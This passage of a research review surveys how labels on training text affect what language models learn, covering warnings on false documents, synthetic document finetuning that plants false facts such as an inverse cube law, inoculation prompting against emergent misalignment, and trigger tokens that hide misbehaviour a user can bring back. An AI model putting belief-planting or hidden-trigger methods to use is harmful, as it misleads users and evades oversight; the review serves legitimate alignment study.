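Labels also seem to have much less effect when they do little to help the model predict its training data. Krasheninnikov's first stage contained about 10,000 questions on which the tags were informative. By contrast, *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a document's apparent credibility barely affected what a model learned from it. In *Epistemic Goggles* (2026), models finetuned on documents marked as fictional identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

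### Sources that are reliable on some subjects

Real sources are often reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Suppose a sports newspaper is right about match results 95% of the time and player transfers 55% of the time, and publishes equal numbers of claims about each, so that it is right 75% of the time overall. A model that gave every claim 75% confidence would be underconfident about results and overconfident about transfers, yet it would look perfectly calibrated across the whole newspaper.

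A model reads a label together with the claim, so it could learn to trust the same label more on some subjects than on others. The experiments here couldn't show whether it does, because the reliability of their labels didn't vary systematically by subject. Berglund and colleagues chose at random which source was right about each chatbot, and Krasheninnikov's tags were equally reliable for every kind of person.

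*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tests how far a record of accuracy in one area leads models to trust claims of another kind. It gives models the track records of fictional informants, then varies whether an informant offers a natural or a spiritual explanation of the same event. The models read the track records in the prompt, so they don't have to learn them in training.

A training version would need only a small change to Berglund's experiment. TechNews could be right about chatbots that translate, and BusinessNews about chatbots that answer factual questions. A model that had learned one rating per source would favour the same source for every new chatbot, while one that had learned where each source is reliable would choose the source according to the chatbot's task.

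## Does a model still believe a document that is labelled false or fictional?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues began every training document with a warning that it was false, but the model usually adopted the false claim anyway. This is surprising given the implicit meta-learning experiments, in which a model learned to absorb less from definitions that began with one random string than from definitions that began with another. A warning in plain English ought to be easier to learn from than a random string.

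### Planting a false fact

Their method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on generated documents that all support one claim. One such claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including the reasons for it and its consequences. A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, generates specific ideas for each kind, and writes and revises the documents.

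This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, to predict the text as in pretraining. In most experiments they planted one false fact per model. They used 24 false facts, grouped into four classes by how badly each clashed with what the model had already learned.

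| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the model's knowledge ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
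| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

Plausible claims were easier to plant. On most tests, the probability that the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success.

### What counts as belief

Because nobody can observe a language model's beliefs directly, the researchers tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it stood by the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

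For the cake claim, a related task might be writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. To challenge the models, the researchers told them that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. The finetuned models mostly kept to the false claims, except for some of the egregious ones.

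Results from the models' activations were more mixed. Ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, tended to classify the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Stricter probes, trained partly on other planted facts, still identified most of the false planted claims, but they missed all the false events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. One of these probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have stored some planted facts a little like hypotheticals.

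These tests are better than just asking the model, but they don't always agree. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a blog post that replicates some earlier work on the method, describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model trained this way might still be playing a role.

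Direct questions can greatly overstate how far a model will act on false statements from its training. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on short false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. They then asked the models yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

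Slocum and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents. The model did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. Varied documents seem to produce something closer to belief than repeated sentences do, so a result for one kind of training text may not hold for the other.

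### A warning on every document

The researchers tried three warnings. The shortest said that the document was synthetic and was in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false story and identified the false parts. A third, meant to be hard to miss, described the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan". In generated chats where an assistant repeats the false claim to a user, they also tried putting a warning in either the user's question or the assistant's reply.

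Finally, they replaced the warning with an instruction. In the chat version, they put the whole false story in a system prompt (text that comes before the conversation and sets the assistant's behaviour), labelled it false, and added "you must pretend as if these facts are true". They removed this prompt before testing the model.

| Marker in the training text | Position | More plausible facts | Egregious facts |
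|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three warnings | Top of each document | Little or no change | Weaker belief |
| Warning | In each chat | No change | Weaker belief |
| Instruction to pretend | Top of each document | Weaker belief on some tests | No belief |
| Instruction to pretend | System prompt of each chat | No belief | No belief |

*Effect on belief compared with unmarked training text, from Slocum and colleagues.*

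The warnings were clear enough for the model. When the researchers asked it whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognised that they were false. Even without a warning, the original model rated the documents on many of the facts as very likely machine-written, but finetuning on them still changed its answers. Teaching the model about the method beforehand with 40,000 paraphrases of an explanatory blog post made no difference either.

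The results for egregious facts are somewhat reassuring, but a warning is least necessary there, because a model already has plenty of evidence against a claim like the inverse cube law. A label would have been most useful for a claim like the one about a golfer's career decision, where the model has much less evidence. The *Epistemic Goggles* result for documents marked as fiction, described in the previous chapter, supports the same conclusion.

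### Respectable names

Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents looked. They replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known real ones in one version, used believable fictional ones in another, and removed all affiliations in a third. None of these changes noticeably affected what the model learned.

Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests. The largest drop came when the model had to read full accounts of the true and false versions and choose between them. These accounts were highly technical, so a model trained on plain language may have been less prepared for them. The rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the researchers couldn't tell which change lowered belief. Making the documents state the claim clearly and agree with one another increased belief much more than using technical language did.

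This doesn't show that models ignore sources altogether. Every document in a given training set supported the same claim, so nothing in the set contradicted it. When Berglund and colleagues trained a model on two invented news outlets that contradicted each other, the model did distinguish between them.

### Invented events, novels and false posts

Most other studies of training on fiction don't test whether the model believes it. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on documents about invented events and found that the models got better at predicting answers to questions about those events. Training on ordinary web text alone didn't have this effect. A model that had stored the events as fiction would give the same answers as one that believed they had happened, so the results don't show whether the models believed the documents.

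*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, a small older language model, each trained on 2 billion words. One was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Proper names were among the words the second model predicted worst. This may be because the mixture led it to confuse fictional characters with real people, or because its training text included less of Wikipedia, where the real names appear. Predicting a name is also a different task from judging whether the person exists.

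Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions, or neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

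After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. The false posts made up less than 2% of the training tokens. Models often repeated the arrest story without the inflated number. When the researchers varied the count and the wording separately, the misleading wording still led to claims of arrests, even when the posts gave the correct count of 24.

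Correcting the sentences themselves therefore removed most of the effect. In *Believe It or Not*, a warning above the text had failed to do this for plausible claims. The comparison is loose because the models, claims and tests all differed. The results also varied considerably between training runs. The three runs on the false posts produced 2, 5 and 8 false assertions out of 12.

Stories can also influence a model's behaviour without making it believe something false. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training older Claude models on stories of AIs behaving well helped to reduce misbehaviour, as the developers intended.

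Human readers don't keep fiction fully separate from their real-world beliefs either. *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency and the Aim of Belief* describes an experiment by Green and Brock in which people read the same narrative as either a short story or a newspaper report. The label made no difference to how much the narrative changed their beliefs. *The Representation of Fictional Information* found that readers used facts from short stories in their judgements about the real world, but kept those facts partly separate from the rest of their knowledge. These studies make it less surprising that a label can be understood and still have little effect, though they don't explain what happens in a neural network.

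### Overlooked, or understood and absorbed anyway?

Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations for why the warnings failed. During training, the model may not use its ability to recognise false documents, or it may recognise them and absorb the content anyway. Their tests can't settle which is right, because asking a model about a document afterwards doesn't show what it computed during a training step.

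Some evidence suggests that models take account of text placed before a document. The warnings did weaken belief in egregiously false claims. The standard version of the method also puts a short, meaningless tag before every synthetic document and leaves the tag out of the loss. Without this tag and ordinary web pages in the training data, finetuned models tended to bring up the planted claim when answering barely related questions. Adding both greatly reduced this, but the models still gave the false answer when the subject came up. The tag seems to have taught the models when to mention the claim without affecting whether they treated it as true.

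This favours the second explanation, though only weakly. A model can use a tag as a cue without working out what a warning sentence implies about the paragraphs below it. *Shared Imagination* (2024) found a related gap. When asked directly, models could often tell that a passage described something unreal, but they were much less likely to choose the option "the concept does not exist" when answering a question about it.

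The effect of the instruction to pretend is harder to explain if labels do not affect learning. The researchers suggest that training with this instruction changes the part of the model used for role-play, but not its ordinary, truthful behaviour. They also checked whether the models trained without the instruction were only pretending. They prompted a model that had not been finetuned to pretend that a false claim was true. It gave false answers to open questions, but largely stopped when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The finetuned models mostly kept to the false claim under scrutiny, so they were probably not just pretending.

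### Inoculation prompting

The instruction to pretend resembles a technique that two teams published in the same month as *Believe It or Not*. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a short instruction to training examples, telling the model to show the behaviour they don't want it to learn. They remove the instruction when the model is in use.

In their simplest experiment, they finetuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put little pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

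They also tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts expressing hostile views on unrelated subjects. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this misalignment in three datasets. For the insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked. A nearly identical instruction that didn't mention them did not work, nor did a meaningless string. MeCo's random labels sped up learning as much as real web addresses did, but a label has to be meaningful to the model to limit what the model generalises.

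Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. The mathematics of training makes this plausible. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$ and a score $s$, the slope of the loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = -(1-p)$$

The closer $p$ is to 1, the less the training step pushes the score up. Suppose a model gives "450" a probability of 2% as the temperature in a cake recipe, so the push is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A warning that something in the document is false might raise the probability to only 5%, since there are many wrong temperatures, and the push would still be 0.95. A prompt that includes the false story and tells the assistant to play along might raise the probability to 90%, reducing the push to 0.10.

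This could explain why the instruction to pretend worked and the short warning didn't, without assuming that the model has a separate part for role-playing. But the longer warning also summarised the false story, which should have made the document's claims easier to predict, yet it barely helped with plausible facts. Predictability therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the warning's own words counted towards the loss and taught the model the story. Another difference is that an inoculation prompt describes how the assistant should behave, whereas a warning describes the document.

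Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest testing instructions before training and choosing the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour. A similar test would be useful for document labels, because a label that doesn't change what a model writes is unlikely to change what it learns.

### Hidden behind the label

Earlier training can give a label the meaning it needs to work. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to answer in Spanish when its prompt was "You are Bob." They then used that sentence as the inoculation prompt, and it worked about as well as a prompt that explicitly mentioned Spanish. A second name, which they had linked to capital letters, worked less well.

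In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on about 300 million tokens of text. The text described AIs that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode marked by that token and well everywhere else. They then finetuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt placing it in quarantine mode. When prompted without the label, the model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers to similar questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same wording in its finetuning prompts but had never been trained on the documents explaining it.

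The method worked with a 120-billion-parameter model but not reliably with smaller and larger ones, and ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well. Prompts that resembled the finetuning prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the special token.

Leaks of this kind are a general problem with inoculation. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also note that a user can bring the behaviour back by typing an English inoculation prompt. In their tests of a version that adds clean examples, typing the prompt produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time. Replacing the English with a trained token that users can't type reduced the rate to 8% or less, though the method failed for sycophancy and harassment. Their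 analysis indicates that the model still contains the behaviour, hidden behind the token.

This is a weakness when the behaviour is harmful, but it is roughly what a developer would want for fiction, since a model should still be able to describe Pierre Bezukhov's day at Borodino when somebody asks about *War and Peace*. However, these experiments measured behaviour rather than factual beliefs. The closest evidence that the same approach works for facts comes from the chats that included an instruction to pretend.

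### Why did random tags work when warnings failed?

One likely reason is that the training did not reward the models for attending to the warning. This is an inference from comparing the experiments, and neither team tested it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags helped the model predict the answers to its training questions. In *Believe It or Not*, every document about a claim carried the same warning and then asserted the claim. A model could lower its loss on these documents equally well by learning that cakes bake at 450°F or by learning that documents with this warning give the temperature as 450°F. The two differ only in what the model would write without the warning, and the rest of the training text was ordinary web pages that presumably almost never mentioned the subject. The instruction to pretend may have worked because the model had already learned during assistant training that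 what it says in a role doesn't carry over to other conversations.

The experiments also differed in that Krasheninnikov's definitions were three words long, while Slocum's documents averaged 500 tokens and repeated the claim in many forms. The effect of the tags was small, and Slocum's tests might have missed a similarly small effect of the warnings. To test the inference, researchers could add questions with correct answers about some of the claims with warnings. If the model then became less likely to believe other claims with the same warning, the missing reward would be the likely cause.

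Two proposals build such a reward into training. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) recommends finetuning on false claims that are labelled false and paired with fact-checkers' corrections, so that the model practises rejecting the claim rather than continuing it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) applies a similar idea to dangerous knowledge. Its method puts a special token on hazardous sentences during further pretraining, then finetunes the model to refuse hazardous questions when the token is absent and answer them when it is present. The token determines which response lowers the loss, so the model has to take it into account to do well in training.

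## Is it better to label poor text or to remove it?

*Mark, Don't Erase* keeps hazardous sentences in the training text and marks them with a token. The obvious alternative is to delete them before training. Developers already delete most of the web for much milder faults. For example, DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1% of Common Crawl (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*).

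Removing a poor text also removes any useful information in it. A badly spelled forum post might contain the only good explanation of how to fix a particular boiler. Labelling keeps the post, but relies on the model to learn the repair without copying the bad spelling.

### A good token and a bad token

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared labelling poor text with removing it, using models of 124 million parameters, each trained from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They tried to reduce three faults: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the PEP 8 style guide.

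An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. The researchers put a "good" token before those that passed a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. This method, which they call conditional training, is much like Keskar and colleagues' control codes, but it uses only two codes and labels much shorter stretches of text. Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. To generate text with the trained model, the researchers started with the "good" token and blocked the "bad" one.

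On average, Detoxify gave text from the ordinary model a 1.41% probability of being toxic, and text from the labelled model 0.11%. The labelled model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at guessing the last word of a passage, so the labels don't seem to have reduced its general ability.

To train the filtered models, the researchers discarded the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest until each model had seen as many tokens as the others. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing each fault, and it beat labelling on code style. But for personal information and code style, filtering moved the model's predictions further than any other method did from those of GPT-3, a much larger model used as the standard of general ability. On actual programming problems, however, only the filtered model did as well as the ordinary one when the models had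 100 attempts at each problem.

The comparison didn't test labelling and filtering on quite equal terms. In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, one of the researchers said that the filter kept the best-scoring 25% of documents, so the model was trained on each about four times. The filter also removed whole documents, while the labels marked single sentences. Deleting only the bad sentences might have done less harm.

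A labelled model can still write the bad text, because it was trained to predict what follows the "bad" token. Someone in the same discussion suggested deleting that token before releasing the model. Even with the token blocked, the labelled model produced steadily worse text over ten rounds of hostile prompts, with no sign of levelling off. So did the filtered model, though both resisted much better than the ordinary one.

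### Five grades of quality

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used labels to make models more capable rather than more polite. A language model with 30 billion parameters scores each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, facts and concision. It then gives an overall score, which becomes one of five labels from "low" to "high". The label goes in front of the document as ordinary text, and the model being trained learns to predict both.

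The score for facts depends on how accurate, numerous and obscure they are. One maths worksheet explains that everyone who lives in Los Angeles lives in California, but that the reverse isn't true. The judge found its facts accurate but gave them 3 out of 5 because they were common knowledge. The worksheet also scored 3 overall, so its label would be "medium" even though everything in it is correct.

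In one experiment, the researchers took a 7.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 95 billion tokens and trained it on about 106 billion more. They labelled only two collections, one of maths and one of code, which made up about 22% of the added text. They then tested the model with each label in the prompt.

| Training | Label in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight tests |
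|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | None | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 46.8 |
| Labelled | None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Labelled | Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Labelled | Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Labelled | Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Labelled | Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| Labelled | High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

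*Scores in per cent, from Cui and colleagues. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.*

The best label raised the average by 6.3 points, but without a label in the prompt the model did no better than one trained on unlabelled text. The benefit here therefore comes from steering the model with the label. One likely reason is that an unlabelled prompt produces a mix of good and poor solutions, as the weighted average over sources would predict, and a label narrows the mix. MeCo's gain was much smaller, but it remained after the labels were removed.

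"High" was not the best label overall. On MBPP, even "low" beat no label by more than nine points, so part of the gain on that test must come from having a label at all. In a related experiment on a code collection, the judge had given its top grade to only about 3.5% of the documents, and these tended to be formulaic. The "high" label led the model to write the kind of code the judge rated highly, but that code didn't always work. Its MBPP programs were longer and more often tried to import libraries missing from the test environment. These import errors ruined 11.7% of its attempts, compared with 4.1% under "medium-low".

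The researchers also replaced the five labels with short written critiques, which raised the average to 55.7%. They chose the critique for the prompt by trying 50 candidates on the tests themselves, so some of this gain may be luck. The same search raised the unlabelled model's score to 49.6%.

Labels can't make unsuitable text useful. A stronger model, already trained on 18 trillion tokens, scored 92.1% on GSM8K. Further training on the maths collection lowered its score to 78.3% without labels and 87.5% with them. The labels made the drop smaller, but for this test it would have been better to leave the collection out.

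### Keeping or dropping the lower grades

Cui and colleagues tested removing lower-graded text from the maths collection. They trained the 7.5-billion-parameter model on the top grade only, the top two grades, or the top three, going through each set one, two, four and eight times. They compared models trained with the same total amount of computing, because one pass through a smaller set uses less.

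The model did better on GSM8K and MATH when the researchers kept more grades of text, and the gap widened with more training. When they kept only the top grade, scores began to fall after about 10²¹ operations, which they attributed to overfitting (learning the particular examples too closely). They conclude that labelling all the text is better than filtering out the poorer part.

The experiment tested only whether to keep lower-grade text once it is labelled, because all three sets carried quality labels. Comparing labelling with filtering would also require a set of filtered text without labels. The published curves cover only the top three grades, so they don't show whether the worst text helps. A developer who filters the whole web also has far more good text and wouldn't need to repeat it so soon.

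Mathematics is also a favourable case for keeping poor text, because a model can still learn algebra from a clumsy solution to an equation, and the steps often make it possible to check the answer. If the text is a clumsy report of a rumour, the model may learn nothing except the rumour.

Labels seem to help less when the text has already been filtered. When Cui and colleagues finetuned a model on OpenThinker, a heavily filtered set of worked solutions, labels raised its average score only from 49.2% to 50.0%.

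### How much poor text can a model tolerate?

Large models may cope with poor text even without labels. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as needed, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text.

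When compute was limited, training on the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough training, though, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. A 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample never caught up with models of the same size trained on the more loosely filtered versions.

The researchers then made junk text by shuffling the words within extra web pages, and added it to the training data. After shuffling, the words of "The capital of France is Paris" would be in no sensible order, but France and Paris would still be near each other. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, in every mixture except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text.

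The shuffled pages did harm at the very start of a text, where the advantage disappeared. Before the first word, the model has no information about whether the page is shuffled. A label would supply it, but Mohri and colleagues didn't try one.

The result is far from practical use on the whole web. With a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text had to be repeated about three times to beat a standard filter when the sample had 2 billion tokens, and about ten times when it had 10 billion. Extrapolating to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ training operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

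They also expect false text to affect models differently from junk. A model of any size should learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. They argue that such text is rare, and had a language model check web pages against exam questions. For each astronomy question, it found an average of 2.03 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. But these are textbook questions, which most people who write about them get right, so the ratio could be much worse for a recent rumour.

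### What quality filters select

Many filters use a classifier that compares web pages with a small reference set of good text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that such a filter doesn't simply pick the pages most like the reference set. An ideal classifier gives a page *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

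where the two probabilities are those of finding the page in the reference set and on the ordinary web. Suppose one page has a probability of 2 in a million in the reference set and 0.1 in a million on the web, while another has 5 in a million in both. The first scores 0.95 and the second 0.5, although the second is more typical of the reference set. The filter rewards pages for being unlike the rest of the web.

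In tests with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering usually raised scores on school science questions. But with most reference sets, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference set.

The researchers also tested whether the scores measure how good a text is to learn from. If one text is better in this sense than another, they reasoned, training on it should help a model predict even the worse text. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling it, but not when they ranked pages by classifier score. They conclude that the scores mainly reflect style and subject, and recommend using filters to remove the worst text rather than to select a small "golden" set.

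A filter of this kind could make a model's beliefs better or worse. Mohri and colleagues analyse a simplified model that answers a question by a vote among the training passages most relevant to it. If a share $p$ of the vote is for the correct answer, their result implies that after filtering the share is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the rate at which wrong passages survive the filter divided by the rate at which correct ones do. Suppose 90% of the vote is correct. If wrong passages survive half as often as correct ones, filtering raises the share to about 95%. If they survive twice as often, it falls to about 82%. A filter for polished prose could have this second effect on a subject where professionals write the falsehoods and forum users write the corrections. A quality label based on the same scores would mark the wrong passages as the better ones.

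### Removing an ability

Removing text can help when the aim is for a model not to know something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the researchers replaced medical tokens in the training text with a placeholder, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, leaving a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing.

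The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with a slight loss in biology and no noticeable loss in other subjects. Teaching it medicine afterwards took 13 times as much medical text as restoring the knowledge in a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a treatment meant to erase that knowledge.

The model lacked medical knowledge but still answered health questions with confident nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. After some training in refusing medical questions, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and hardly ever refused ordinary ones by mistake. A model trained with whole documents removed did badly here, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

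For toxicity, by contrast, earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising it. The researchers suggest that a model can easily detect medical words it has never learned, but toxic text uses mostly familiar words, so a model must have seen examples to recognise it. The same probably applies to satire, hoaxes and rumours.

### Choosing by aim

If the goal is better performance, the choice depends on whether computing or text is scarcer. A developer with more web text than it can train the model on should remove the worst of it, since every page of junk takes the place of a better one. When good text is running out, it makes more sense to keep the poorer text, and labels are an easy way to limit the harm. Labels may matter most for small models, because large ones seem able to distinguish good text from poor without them, but nobody has compared labelled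 and unlabelled text across model sizes in this setting.

If the goal is to change how a model behaves by default, the case for labelling poor text is stronger than the case for removing it. A model that has read insults labelled as bad can avoid writing them and still recognise them, which a chatbot or a moderation tool needs to do. But the developer has to accept that someone could still get the model to write insults.

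If developers want a model to lack certain knowledge, they have to remove the text that contains it. If they only label a recipe for a poison, the recipe is still in the training text.

Correcting a model's beliefs doesn't quite fall under any of these aims, and none of these experiments measured it. Removing a false claim should work better than adding a disclaimer to it, if the developer can find every copy. But a model that had never read about the retracted vaccine paper in *The Lancet* would have trouble explaining what was wrong with it. Keeping the paper together with the retraction would be more useful, but that requires text explaining the error, which neither a filter nor a quality grade provides.

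## Do source labels make models better judges of credibility?

Keeping a retracted paper in the training text helps only if the model learns to give more weight to the retraction than to the paper. A source label provides a basis for doing so, but the model must also learn what the label implies about accuracy and apply that when it answers.

### Calibration for a single source

Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. For $n$ claims from one source $s$, the gap between the two is

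$$g_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the model's confidence that claim $i$ is true, and $t_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 claims from an outlet, and 60 of them are true. The gap is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so the model is overconfident about this outlet by 20 percentage points.

If the model also gave 80% confidence to 100 claims from an outlet that is always right, its average confidence would equal its overall accuracy. Researchers would see the gap between confidence and accuracy only if they measured each source separately.

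The Brier score, another common measure, averages the squared difference between $c_i$ and $t_i$, so lower is better. The model scores 0.28 on the outlet that is right 60% of the time. It would have scored 0.24 with 60% confidence in every claim, and 0.25 even with 50%.

The model could have arrived at 80% in two ways. It may have wrongly estimated that the outlet is right 80% of the time. Or it may have correctly estimated 60% but failed to use that estimate, perhaps because the claims were confidently written. To find out which happened, researchers have to ask the model about the outlet as well as the claims. The remedies also differ, because more information about outlets won't help a model that doesn't use the estimate it already has.

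### The SMeL Test

In the SMeL Test, Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources. These ranged from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous conspiratorial rants. The tested models read these labelled documents among irrelevant web pages, with instructions to disregard untrustworthy sources.

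The test has three tasks. In the first, the model gets a single unreliable document that answers a factual question, and should say it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different answers, and the model should give the answer from the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from two such documents and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one.

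| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, with fan fiction as the only relevant source | 99.8 | 71.3 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Question, with fan fiction contradicting *Britannica* | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Summary from fan fiction and *Britannica* | 29.5 | 6.7 | 33.5 | 48.7 |

*Error rates in per cent, from Ahdritz and Kleiman.*

When *Britannica* and the fan fiction conflicted, OpenAI's o3 gave *Britannica*'s answer 97% of the time, so it could evidently tell them apart. But when it had only the fan fiction, it almost never answered that it didn't know. Models that reason before answering were much better at resolving contradictions, but that advantage shrank or disappeared in the summaries. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan for its answer described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but the answer still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program"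 that only the fan fiction mentioned.

The researchers also used 413 pairs of real articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a conflicting detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24% of these, mostly by answering "I don't know". When asked to explain, it usually described the Reuters article as more trustworthy. The test counts "I don't know" as an error, but a careful reader might also be unsure about the colour of a shirt. The test doesn't collect stated confidence, which would show whether Gemini leaned towards Reuters.

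GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models from 2025, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones. The test also has no version without source labels, so it can't show how much the labels helped.

### One outlet at a time

To isolate a label's effect, researchers have to change the source while keeping the claim the same. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a named news outlet had given a particular figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

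The 132 outlets varied in popularity and in reliability, which the team took from a composite of existing ratings. If $P_1$ is the model's first answer, $P_2$ its second and $R$ the outlet's reliability, the benchmark's measure of "source discernment" is

$$\rho(|P_1 - P_2|,\; R)$$

where $\rho$ is a rank correlation. It is 1 if the model always moves further for a more reliable outlet, and 0 if reliability makes no difference.

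The models scored between 0.02 and 0.06 on source discernment. When two outlets gave equally wrong figures for the same question, the models moved further in response to the more reliable outlet only 51% or 52% of the time. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures, but no better at weighing sources. GPT-5 was the best at moving towards true figures, but scored 0.03 on source discernment.

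Ashkinaze and colleagues then tested whether the models misjudged sources or failed to use their judgements. They had the models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert ratings, so the models had limited knowledge of the outlets. How much the models changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and only 0.09 with the experts'. Both failures therefore contributed to poor source discernment. Rating the outlet first improved discernment, but from a very low starting point.

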